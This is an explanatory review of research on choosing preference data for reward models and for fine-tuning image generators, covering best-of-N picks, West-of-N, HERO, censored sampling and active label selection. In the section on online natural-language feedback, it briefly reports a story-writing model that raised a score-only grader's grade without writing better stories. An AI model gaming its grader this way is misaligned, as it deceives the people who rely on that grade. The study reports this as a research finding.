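With few labelled pairs, the numerator is large, so dividing it by N² reduces the error a lot. With many pairs, the error is already small, so a larger N improves it little and still reduces connectivity. They advise using a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N when labels are cheap, using the saved computing for more pairs.

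The bound probably understates the disadvantage of a large N, because it assumes a fixed range of possible scores, while the margins the reward model has to fit widen as N grows. Pairs with wide margins also carry little Fisher information, since the factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 at a margin of 2.2 but 0.003 at a margin of 5.9.

### Shaping the base distribution

Raising N widens every margin. To widen particular margins, a developer can instead change the base distribution, either by generating the outputs with a different model or by filtering them before raters pick. The margin between a better output y and a worse output z grows faster with N when more of the base distribution lies between them. Pukdee and colleagues call this share the between mass. It equals F(y) − F(z), the share of the base distribution that ranks above z and no higher than y.

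Suppose the developer raises the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers the other four to 0.125 each. In the best-versus-independent version at N = 4, the margin between B and D rises from 2.46 to 4.30, because C lies between them. The margin between A and B falls from 0.75 to 0.43. Mediocre outputs are therefore useful because they widen the margin between the outputs ranked above and below them.

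The same between mass adds more to the margin at the bottom of the scale, because the margin depends on the ratio of the two F values rather than their difference. For each extra candidate, a between mass of 0.2 adds about 0.69 to the margin between D and E, but only 0.22 to the margin between A and B.

For safety training, where the important comparisons are between harmful and acceptable answers, Pukdee and colleagues recommend a base distribution with many flawed but harmless answers. For mathematics, they recommend a model strong enough that many of its outputs are near-misses, falling between plausible mistakes and correct solutions. For general use, they suggest spreading the outputs across the middle and upper part of the quality range.

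### What the experiments found

The synthetic experiment used 16 random vectors as both the prompts and the possible responses. A small neural network defined the true scores, and the reward model was a network of the same design, trained on best-versus-independent pairs. With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 pairs or more, N = 2 was at least as accurate as any larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

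The reversal came in conditions that never occur in language model training. Sixteen prompts with 16 responses each allow only 1,920 different comparisons, so 131,072 pairs average about 68 per comparison. In real preference data, most pairs of outputs occur once or not at all.

In a more realistic test, Pukdee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, answer prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model was a copy of the same model with frozen weights and one trainable layer on top. Larger sets again helped when there were few pairs. A dataset of 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required generating twice as many outputs (32,768 rather than 16,384). With enough pairs, smaller sets did as well as larger ones but never better, although they had done better in the synthetic data. The researchers suggest that coverage matters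 less here because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible outputs. Best-versus-worst pairs beat best-versus-random pairs when data was scarce and did about equally well when it was plentiful. Three other language models showed the same broad pattern, with more variation between runs on small datasets.

Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model, picked the best and worst outputs in place of human raters and also supplied the correct answers for the test. The experiment therefore measured how well one reward model could copy another from a limited number of noise-free picks. It did not test the effect of rater mistakes, such as picking the fourth-best of 16 answers as the best. The study also did not train a language model with the resulting reward model, so it does not show whether that language model would be any better.

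Pukdee and colleagues tested the between-mass principle on three tasks, using 512 best-versus-random pairs per task at N = 4. They raised or lowered the share of outputs whose scores fell within a band 30 percentiles wide, and moved the band up and down the score range.

| Task | Changes that raised accuracy | Changes that lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | More low-scoring outputs | More high-scoring outputs, or fewer low-scoring ones |
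| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Fewer medium-scoring outputs | More high-scoring outputs |
| General requests (UltraFeedback) | Fewer medium-to-high-scoring outputs | More medium-to-high-scoring outputs |

The safety result is the clearest, and it matches the prediction. The mathematics result is harder to explain, because the advice was to have many near-misses, but the best change removed outputs from the middle. Pukdee and colleagues point out that the model was already strong at these problems. Its typical output scored around 25, about the same as the correct answers in the test, while the wrong answers averaged around 15. The middle of the model's own range was therefore above the scores that separate correct answers from wrong ones. This explanation is reasonable, but they gave it after seeing the results, and anyone applying the principle to a new task would first need to know which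 range of scores matters.

The mathematics test was also partly circular. Skywork-Reward-V2 often scored wrong solutions above correct ones, so the researchers kept only test pairs in which it scored the correct solution at least 2 points higher.

### How much human work is in a pick

The advice to use large sets when labels are scarce is mainly for projects that depend on human raters. It is based on counting each pair as one label, whether the rater looked at two outputs or 16. Pukdee and colleagues accept that picking from a larger set takes more work, but they argue that the extra work can be modest because a tournament finds the best of N outputs in at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, or four comparisons for 16 outputs.

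Finding the best of N outputs takes at least N − 1 comparisons. OpenDSA, an online computer science textbook, proves this by noting that every output except the best must lose at least once, and each comparison produces at most one new loser. A knockout tournament needs only this minimum. With 16 outputs, its four rounds contain eight, four, two and one comparisons, for a total of 15. Khan explains in the lecture slides *Searching and Sorting* that finding both the best and the worst takes 3N/2 − 2 comparisons when N is even. The first round divides the outputs into winners and losers, so the best must be among the winners and the worst among the losers.

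Applied to the two UltraFeedback datasets that gave equal accuracy, this reverses the apparent saving.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Comparisons per pair | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 2 | 8,192 | 1 | 8,192 |
| N = 16, best only | 2,048 | 15 | 30,720 |
| N = 16, best and worst | 2,048 | 22 | 45,056 |

Finding the best outputs at N = 16 by comparing two at a time would take a team 30,720 comparisons, almost four times as many as labelling the N = 2 dataset. Each comparison is itself a labelled pair, so training on only 2,048 pairs afterwards would be wasteful.

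Larger sets can therefore save human time only if people can pick from a set faster than they can compare its members two at a time. To break even here, picking the best of 16 outputs must take no longer than four ordinary comparisons. That seems unlikely with long texts, because the pick requires reading 16 outputs and four comparisons require reading only eight. It is plausible with images, since a person can take in a whole grid at a glance. Pukdee and colleagues also give images as their example of an easy pick.

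Raters can also manage small sets of short texts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first studies to train a language model on human choices, people read an excerpt from a book and picked the best of four continuations. Results were similar with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 samples, but worse with fewer. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), which adapts outputs to individual users, describes picking one winner from a large pool as impractical. Its method has users compare the current favourite with one challenger at a time.

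Using only one pair per set also discards most of the information the rater provided. Picking the best of 16 outputs settles 15 pairs, and picking the worst too brings the total to 29. Pukdee and colleagues analyse the usual practice of keeping only one pair per set, so their results do not show how well large sets would work if the reward model learned from all the settled pairs.

### Letting a model pick the extremes

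The effort of picking hardly matters if a model does it. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *West-of-N* (a blend of "worst" and "best" of N), before the theory existed. They trained a preference model on half of a human dataset, had a language model write 64 outputs for each prompt in the other half, and used the preference model to run a knockout tournament for the best and the worst. They then trained a new reward model on an equal mixture of the human pairs and these artificial best-worst pairs.

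The method raised accuracy on unseen human comparisons by up to about 2.3%, while doubling the human data raised it by about 1%. Pace and colleagues also used a dataset of Reddit post summaries to compare ways of making the artificial pairs. The last column shows how often the output that each reward model ranked highest out of 64 beat a single ordinary output, as judged by a separate model trained on human comparisons.

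| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human data | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus model-labelled pairs, N = 2 | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best-versus-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Ordinary model-labelled pairs did slight harm, because the preference model had to label close calls and often got them wrong. The best and worst of 64 outputs are far enough apart that it rarely mislabels which is better. Pace and colleagues also prove that if the preference model's probabilities are never off by more than ε, a best-versus-worst pair has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. That condition is strong, because picking the most extreme scores from 64 outputs also tends to pick the outputs the model misjudges most. The researchers looked for this problem and did not find it at N = 64.

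Errors by the picker could also explain why best-versus-random pairs lowered accuracy here but worked well for Pukdee and colleagues. In their study, the reward model that picked the outputs also defined the right answer, so a random rejected response was always labelled correctly. A picker that makes mistakes needs the wider gap between best and worst. The same should apply to human raters who make mistakes, although neither study tested that.

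The artificial pairs look better against human data than they should, for two reasons. First, the human pairs contained outputs from other language models, while the artificial pairs came from the same model whose outputs the reward model would later score. Pace and colleagues name this as a likely reason for the difference, and human labels on that model's own outputs might have helped just as much. Second, the preference model that picked the best and worst outputs compared them two at a time, which tends to be more accurate than scoring them singly. It reached 72.5% on the Reddit data by itself, the same as the new reward model, so some of the improvement probably came from transferring the preference model's existing accuracy to the reward model.

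Pace and colleagues then repeated the process, using each new reward model to pick the next pairs from a freshly trained language model. This reduced the gains in accuracy on human comparisons but made the reward model better at finding good outputs from the current language model, which is what it is used for in training.

Pairing the highest-scoring output with the lowest has since become the conventional method, according to *DCRM* (2025), a study of how to choose pairs for preference training. *DCRM* proposes instead searching all possible pairs in a pool for the one that does best on a different measure of quality. Other papers keep the self-training but don't search for the best and worst outputs. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) has a reward model label existing pairs, keeps only the labels the model is confident about, and repeats the process. *ConsistRM*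 (2026) applies self-training to reward models that write a critique before naming the better answer. It favours critiques that agree in meaning and judgements that stay the same across attempts.

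## Fine-tuning image generators from a few picked images

A person can pick the best of 64 candidate images, and several research groups have used such picks to change what an image generator produces. Most of these generators are diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random numbers, called noise, and removes a little of the randomness at each of 20 to 50 steps until an image remains. Different noise gives a different image for the same prompt.

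### How HERO turns picks into a reward

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on one prompt at a time. In each round, the generator makes 64 or 128 images. A rater marks the good ones, then picks the best of those. Unmarked images count as bad.

A small neural network then learns an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents an image. Training takes one good and one bad image at a time and tries to make this loss small:

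max(0, d(best, good) − d(best, bad) + 0.5)

Here d is the distance between two images as the network represents them, for example one minus their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way. If the good image is 0.1 from the best and the bad one 0.3, the loss is 0.3, and training pulls the good image closer and pushes the bad one away. Once the bad image is at least 0.5 further from the best than the good one is, the loss is zero. (The paper describes d as a similarity, but the printed formula would then push good images away from the best.)

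Each image's reward is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the best image's embedding. The best image gets 1 and the others usually get less, which turns good/bad labels into a continuous scale. The method uses every label in the batch, while the usual practice is to keep one pair per candidate set.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator. It treats each denoising step as a decision and raises the probability of the steps that led to high-reward images. To save time, it trains only a small set of added weights and learns from only a few of the steps. In one task, training on 5 steps instead of 20 cut the training time per round from about 10 minutes to 2.5.

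HERO saves the noise that produced each good image and starts the next batch from new noise drawn close to it, rather than from fresh noise. The best image ratio, β, is the share of new images that start near the best image's noise. Each of the rest starts near the noise of a randomly chosen good image, which may also be the best one. With β = 0.5 and eight good images, about 36 of the next 64 images start near the best image's noise, and about four start near the noise of each other good image.

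### What the labels achieved

Four tasks used 512 labels each, from eight rounds of 64 images. Hiranaka and colleagues compared HERO with the original model, with the same model using a longer prompt written by GPT-4, and with DreamBooth, an earlier method that fine-tunes a generator on a few example images. DreamBooth's examples were the rater's four favorite images from the first batch.

| Prompt | Original model | Longer prompt | DreamBooth | HERO |
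|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 80.7% |
| Black cat sitting in a cardboard box | 42.2% | 36.5% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| Narcissus by a spring, with its reflection | 40.6% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41.2% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 99.5% |

The figures are success rates under written criteria. For example, no part of the cat's body may pass through the box. The advantage is large for the rose and the cat. A better prompt nearly solved the mountain task, and four picked images were almost enough for the narcissus.

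Three raters each trained a model for every task and judged every method's results for their own run. This is a reasonable test of a tool meant to fit one person's intentions, but it does not show whether other people would agree with the judgments. The judged images came from the final round, so they were generated from starting noise close to that of images the rater had already approved. The success rates therefore measure the fine-tuned generator and its stored noise together.

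The hardest task was to draw a normal hand, with five fingers and a possible pose. The original model succeeded 11.9% of the time, and HERO reached 34.2% after 1,152 labels. Hiranaka and colleagues compare this with D3PO, a version of DPO for diffusion models, which reached 33.3% after about 5,000 labels, and conclude that HERO needs less than a quarter as much feedback.

D3PO, from *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), normally learns from pairs of images. It treats every denoising step that led to the preferred image as better than the matching step for the other image, so with 20 steps, one comparison supplies 20 training examples. To make images match their prompts better in general, the researchers collected preferences from 16 raters on 4,000 pairs in each of ten rounds, 40,000 comparisons in total. A separate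 group of five raters then judged images for 300 prompts and favoured D3PO's image 55.7% of the time, against 18.7% for the best of three alternatives.

The hand task, however, does not test best picks against pairwise comparisons, because Yang and colleagues sorted 1,000 images per round into deformed and normal, and for D3PO, the normal ones counted as better. Hiranaka and colleagues also took the 33.3% from the D3PO paper instead of running the method again, so different people decided which hands were normal. The saving could come from the embedding or the reused noise as much as from the best pick.

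### What the best pick adds

Hiranaka and colleagues ran a better test of the best pick by changing how HERO uses it. They did this for the narcissus task, with 512 labels per version and 200 test images.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40% |
| Similarity to the good images, without a trained embedding | 76% |
| 1 for good images, 0 for bad ones | 78% |
| Similarity to the average good image, with the embedding | 82% |
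| Similarity to the best image, with the embedding | 91% |

Plain good/bad rewards account for most of the improvement. Using the best image as the target adds 13 percentage points over those rewards alone, and 9 points over using the average good image. A single image is a consistent target, while an average can blend images that are good in different ways.

The comparison probably understates the role of the best pick. The 82% version still uses it to train the embedding, and no version removes it entirely. But the result comes from one task, and with 200 test images, the 9-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, not counting variation between training runs.

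Picking the best image also takes little time. Raters needed about half a second to label an image good or bad, and usually 3 to 5 seconds to pick the best, because they had already seen the whole batch. At that rate, 512 labels and eight best picks take about five minutes, not counting the wait between rounds.

Relying on one image is risky, though, because a poor pick can mislead the next round of training images. Hiranaka and colleagues tested different values of the best image ratio, β, on the cat task. With β = 1, every new image started near the best image's noise. Early results varied widely between runs, and the final success rate averaged 70.8%. With β = 0, the starting points were spread evenly over the good images. The final rate was similar, but training was less likely to settle on a mediocre result. They chose β = 0.5, which did best at 75%, but that is only about four points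 higher, and the three runs had a standard deviation of 13 points.

A high ratio may also make the images more alike. Hiranaka and colleagues did not report diversity for each ratio, but they measured it in the finished models as one minus the average similarity between images in a batch. HERO's images were slightly less varied than the original model's. Someone who wants one good picture can accept less variety, but the loss matters more in a generator that many people will use.

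### Learning from a few unwanted images

In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) tried to make a generator produce fewer unwanted images. They labelled images as acceptable or unwanted, without picking a best one, and trained a small reward model to estimate r(x), the probability that image x is acceptable. They aimed to draw images with probability proportional to p(x) × r(x), where p(x) is the generator's original probability of producing x. If 25% of the generator's images were unwanted, and r were 0.01 for those and 0.99 for the rest, the unwanted share would fall to about 0.3%.

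The generator's weights stay the same. Each denoising step uses the reward model's gradient to shift the image slightly in the direction that would make it more acceptable.

| Unwanted images | Unwanted examples used | Labelling time | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | 10 | under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Churches with a watermark | 30 | about 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
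| Tench (a fish) with a human face in view | 30 | up to 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Bedrooms with visible errors | 100 | about 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
| "A photo of a human" with stray text | 100 | up to 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

When unwanted images are rare, most of the work is finding them. Finding the 100 faulty bedroom images took about 900 labels. To get more from each label, Yoon and colleagues trained five reward models on the same unwanted images, each with a different random sample of acceptable ones, and multiplied their outputs, so one low score is enough to count against an image. In the watermark task, 3.8% of generated images were still unwanted with a single model trained on all the labelled images, compared with 1.4% with the five models. Extra guidance steps reduced that to 0.76%.

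Most of the fish images were unwanted, so the researchers labelled them in three small rounds, each time using images from the partly corrected process. This left 2.2% unwanted before the extra guidance, compared with 6.8% when they labelled the same number of images at once. Steering also worked better than discarding images with low scores. With the first round's reward model, steering left 17.8% unwanted, while discarding left about 30% and threw away more than 70% of the output.

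Measuring these results took thousands more labels. Yoon and colleagues provided all the training labels themselves and checked only by eye whether the images remained varied. Their method is also not designed to improve the acceptable images.

### From one prompt to one person's taste

HERO and censored sampling used generators that are old by 2026 standards. Newer work often tries to learn what a particular person likes across many prompts. Some of it leaves the generator unchanged, as Yoon and colleagues did.

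*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores each image on 50 visual dimensions, derived from about 500 attributes such as art style and mood. A user's reward is a weighted sum of the 50 scores, with the weights fitted to that user's past choices using the Bradley-Terry model. If a user has made few choices, their weights stay close to those of the whole population. The method was tested on 631 people from a public dataset, with 50 unseen pairs per person. For people with 31 to 60 training pairs, personal weights predicted 77.1% of choices, compared with 69.3% for one set of weights shared by everybody. Images steered by the personal rewards had a win rate of 63.0% against the ordinary generator's images.

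Eight examples may be enough to show a general preference. *Premier* (2026) learns from eight images that a user liked, and human experts preferred its results to those of competing methods. However, the experts judged on the user's behalf, after looking at six images the user had liked.

*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for generating a specific image that a user has in mind. The user repeatedly picks one or more images from a small set, typically answering up to 50 questions, and the program uses the answers to choose the next set. Thirty outside volunteers judged which final image came closest to the target, and the method did better than five alternatives. Using separate judges avoids a problem in HERO, where raters evaluated their own models.

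*It Takes Two to Tango* (2025) reviews how earlier image-generation papers used human judges and finds that there is no standard number of judges and that many papers do not report how many they used. Adding judges also does not settle differences in taste. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), which collected 70,000 personal ratings, reports that ratings remain difficult to predict when users strongly disagree, and that near-ties add noise.

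### When a handful of picks is enough

Both HERO and censored sampling need a generator that can already produce what the rater wants. If the first batch contains no good image, HERO has no example to learn from. The labels make the generator produce good images more reliably, which takes far less information than teaching it a new ability.

HERO's target is also narrow, because it learns one prompt at a time and a successful blue rose has the same few properties in every image. Hiranaka and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator with PickScore, a reward model that had learned general taste from 584,000 comparisons. This worked less well than HERO, which used only a few hundred labels specific to the task. The PickScore version reached 71.0% on the rose and only 37.5% on the mountain view, below the original model. The researchers suggest that the mountain result was low because people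 usually prefer a landscape without a window frame.

The rater must also want the same thing throughout. In *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (2026), 15 people steered a generator by clicking on images, with instructions to begin with a clear subject and keep their preferences stable during a session.

Much of the learning happens before the rater starts. For their harder tasks, Yoon and colleagues began with a network that could already recognise objects in photographs, which they describe as essential. HERO's small network takes Stable Diffusion's compressed representation of each image as input. Bai and colleagues fit only 50 weights per person because they had already trained the scoring system on about 36,000 image pairs.

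Long text does have this last advantage, since reward models usually start as pretrained language models, but raters can't label it as quickly. At 240 words a minute, reading 64 answers of 400 words each would take nearly two hours, whereas HERO's raters could label 64 images in about half a minute. A general assistant also has to answer many kinds of prompt, so there is no single best answer that all the others should resemble. Even for one prompt, a wrong answer can closely resemble a right one, as when two answers about the South African president differ only in the name.

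The steering is also harder to transfer to language models. An image can change slightly at every denoising step, and noise close to a good image's noise tends to give a similar image. A language model chooses separate words, and one different word early on can change the rest of the answer. In 2023, Yoon and colleagues knew of no comparable result for language models. Short texts with one obvious fault, such as product descriptions that contain a banned phrase, come closest to meeting the conditions, because raters can check them quickly and the target is narrow.

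## Whether to spend labels on clear contrasts or close calls

A team that can afford 5,000 human comparisons has to decide which pairs of outputs to show its raters. It can pick pairs that differ greatly in quality, as the best and worst of a set usually do, so that raters seldom get them wrong. Or it can pick the pairs its model is least able to rank, so that the raters' answers add information the model could not have predicted.

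### Fewer mistakes on clear contrasts

A rater with a personal factor β picks the better output with probability σ(β × margin), so wider margins mean fewer mistakes.

| Margin | Skilled rater (β = 1) | Careless rater (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 65% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88% |

Once the margin is wide, each extra point of margin divides a skilled rater's error rate by about 2.7. A careless rater improves much more slowly and needs a margin of 15 to be as accurate as the skilled rater is at 3. At a margin of 0.5, about 475 of every 1,000 labels from the careless rater would be wrong.

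The usual objection to clear contrasts, that anyone can guess the outcome, applies mainly to skilled raters. For them, the factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher information falls about fivefold as the margin grows from 0.5 to 3. For careless raters, it falls only from 0.249 to 0.229, because their answers are hard to predict at either margin.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether clear contrasts also make better training data. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons, and used it to score both outputs in each pair. They called the absolute difference between the two scores the pair's preference difference. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest differences and used it to train a language model.

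They start from the fact that most pairs get only one label, so the loss treats a 60:40 preference the same as a 95:5 one. Measuring a near-even preference to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take up to 97 labels per pair. They show mathematically that the error from using a single label is smaller when margins are large and similar across the dataset. When a pair gets the likelier label, the squared error is ((1 − p) × margin)², which rises until the margin reaches about 1.3 and then falls. The argument therefore favours wide margins over moderate ones, but not over near-ties.

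| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best high-difference subset | Share of pairs in high-difference subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Win rates are measured against the dataset's own chosen responses, with GPT-4 as the judge. With DPO, the best high-difference subset raised Llama 2's win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%. Lin and colleagues picked the best subset size after seeing the results, which biases the comparison with the full dataset in the subsets' favor, but they did the same for the random subsets. They found that subsets with 50% to 60% of the data worked best, and suggest that with less data the reward model learns too simple a preference.

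Some of the gain probably came from removing bad labels. When GPT-4 judged a sample of the pairs, it agreed with the human label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. However, people had labelled every pair before the filtering, so the method reduced the amount of training data needed but saved no rater time.

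To save rater time, a team has to predict which pairs will be clear contrasts. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, did this with answers from 30 language models to each prompt. A group of small networks scored every answer, and the spread of their scores gave each answer an upper and a lower bound. One of the paper's rules picks the pair with the largest gap between one answer's upper bound and the other's lower bound. If one answer scores 2 ± 1 and another scores 0 ± 0.5, the gap is 3 − (−0.5) = 3.5. The rule therefore favours pairs that are probably far apart, but it also picks some that only might be, because uncertain scores widen the gap.

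Rules of this type did better than rules that selected the most uncertain pairs, both for reward models and for language models trained with DPO. They needed as little as one-sixth of the labelled data to match or beat older ways of building a dataset. A large language model supplied the labels, so the experiment does not show how much human error the wider gaps would have prevented.

### When the worst output is a poor contrast

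Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that training with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs for each prompt, the pair with the widest score gap, works less well when there are many outputs to choose from. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 45.2% with five outputs per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find better pairs, they generated 200 outputs per prompt and scored them with a reward model. They took the highest and lowest scores, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven points make 21 possible pairs. They trained four starting models on each, which gave 84 models to compare. The table shows a follow-up with 400 outputs per prompt for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

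| Score of the rejected response | Highest-scoring output chosen | Output at two standard deviations above the mean chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two above | 28.4% | – |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions with a language model as judge, and are corrected for answer length. Rejected responses worked well when their scores were between the mean and two standard deviations below it. Using the lowest-scoring output as the rejected response lowered the win rate by about seven points, and using one nearly as good as the chosen response lowered it far more.

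One plausible explanation is that the worst of 400 outputs is often broken. Suppose it answers the question about South Africa's president by repeating one word for a page. A model can distinguish it from the best answer by the repetition alone, without learning why "Cyril Ramaphosa" is better than "Jacob Zuma". Xiao and colleagues instead attribute the result to overfitting. Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs gave the lowest training loss but a worse model, which fits either explanation.

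Their remedy is to reject the worst of five random outputs and choose the best of all the outputs. Performance then generally improved as they increased the number of outputs from five to 200. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an output two standard deviations below the mean. If scores were normally distributed, it would average only about 1.2 standard deviations below, but judging by the table, this difference hardly matters.

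The warning may apply mainly to DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs. Pace and colleagues got good results training a reward model on the best and worst of 64 outputs.

DPO also has trouble with close pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between their ratings from a language model, and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance fell steadily from the widest group to the narrowest. When two answers are nearly alike, DPO can lower the probability of both. Pang and colleagues got better results by using DPO on the clear pairs and then training the model to imitate the chosen answer in the close ones. This makes use of good text in pairs that are already labelled, but imitation doesn't use the comparison, so the result is a weak reason to buy more close comparisons.

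### Sending people the likely mistakes

The best argument for labeling close calls is that a label has little value if the model could already predict it. At a predicted margin of 3, a label that contradicts the prediction shifts the scores about 20 times as much as one that confirms it.

*RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback; Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for the easy labels and people for its likely mistakes. GPT-4o first labels every pair. A reward model learns from those labels and scores the same pairs, and the program sorts them by how much higher GPT-4o's preferred output scores than the other. Labels at the top of the list fit the pattern in the rest of the data, while those near the bottom, where the difference is small or negative, are doubtful.

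The program automatically reverses the most negative labels, and people label the pairs just above those in the list. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on GPT-4o's labels from the upper part of the list. The cycle then repeats. To concentrate the human work, Xu and colleagues ran this cycle on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest.

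On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when humans labeled 6% of the full dataset. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when humans labeled 7%. Language models were then trained with DPO and compared with the same model before preference training.

| Source of the labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
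| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human corrections helped little without extra weight on human labels and the removal of doubtful machine labels. In a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds with both steps raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without them, accuracy reached only 75.8%.

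The "human" labels in these experiments were unusually clean. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They then treated the new labels as correct and as the answers their raters would give. They did this because the original labels contained many errors, and DPO did work better after the reversals. But the reversals also removed most of the mistakes that people make on hard pairs, and those mistakes are the main argument against asking people about hard pairs. The labels that remained were also easy for another reward model to learn. With real raters, each mistake on a targeted pair would count four times.

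### Hard for the model, easy for people

A pair can be hard for a model without being a close call for a person. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use this difference to choose which pairs to label. Their model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks predict which answer in each pair a person would choose. The rater gets the pair on which the predictions vary most.

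Suppose all the networks give 50% for one pair, while for a second pair half of them give 10% and half give 90%. Both pairs average 50%, so a rule based on the smallest predicted margin would rank them equally. The variance is 0 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second. In an example from the paper, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least useful pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would waste a rater's time. The most useful is "positive" and "Neutral.", which a person can judge immediately.

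With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched standard training on 200,000. The often-quoted 1,000-fold reduction is only a projection for a million choices. Another language model simulated the raters, though its choices included Bradley-Terry noise.

The choice of pairs explains only part of the tenfold saving. The standard version collected all its comparisons from the starting model, while the new method updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. With these regular updates, even random pairs did much better than the standard version.

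These results seem to conflict with those of Melikidze and colleagues, who found that uncertain pairs made worse training data than pairs with wide gaps. One difference is that Asghari and colleagues collected labels on uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, but trained the language model partly on the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. This difference cannot fully explain the conflict, because wide gaps also gave Melikidze and colleagues better reward models. Asghari and colleagues compared their rule only with choosing pairs at random, so nobody knows whether choosing pairs with wide gaps would have worked as well in their setting.

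### Longer judgements of fewer outputs

Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to get more information from each judgement. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had an expert write a detailed critique of each output and score it. A cheaper model learned to grade the same way and supervised the training of another model. As that model changed, the expert judged new outputs so that the grader could keep up.

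Claude Opus models stood in for the human experts. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI safety experiments. Ye and Benton measured how much of the possible improvement each method recovered, where 100% is the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

| Model in training | How the grader learned | Reduction in expert samples | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
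| Qwen3-8B | From instructions or examples in its prompt | 50 times | Up to 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning on critiques, small budget | Up to 20 times | About 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning on critiques, large budget | 3 times | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | From instructions in its prompt | 30 times | Up to 35% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuning on critiques | 10 times | 100% |

Changing the grader's prompt added nothing for Haiku, since the grader recovered 39% with no expert feedback except checks on when to stop. But the written critiques mattered. A Qwen grader that learned only from scores failed sooner because the story-writing model found ways to raise its grade without writing better stories.

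Using fewer samples may not save work, since a person takes much longer to write a critique than to pick one of two answers. The method makes most sense when reading the output takes so long that a few more minutes of writing add little. Ye and Benton also tried asking about the outputs on which the grader was least consistent, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither approach did better than random selection, although they tested this only for graders that learned from their prompts.

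### Matching the pairs to the raters and the task

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea of how wide the margin should be. Suppose that answers with scores twice as far apart also differ twice as much in their features. For a reward model that adds up weighted features, the information in one comparison is then proportional to

(β × margin)² × p(1 − p)

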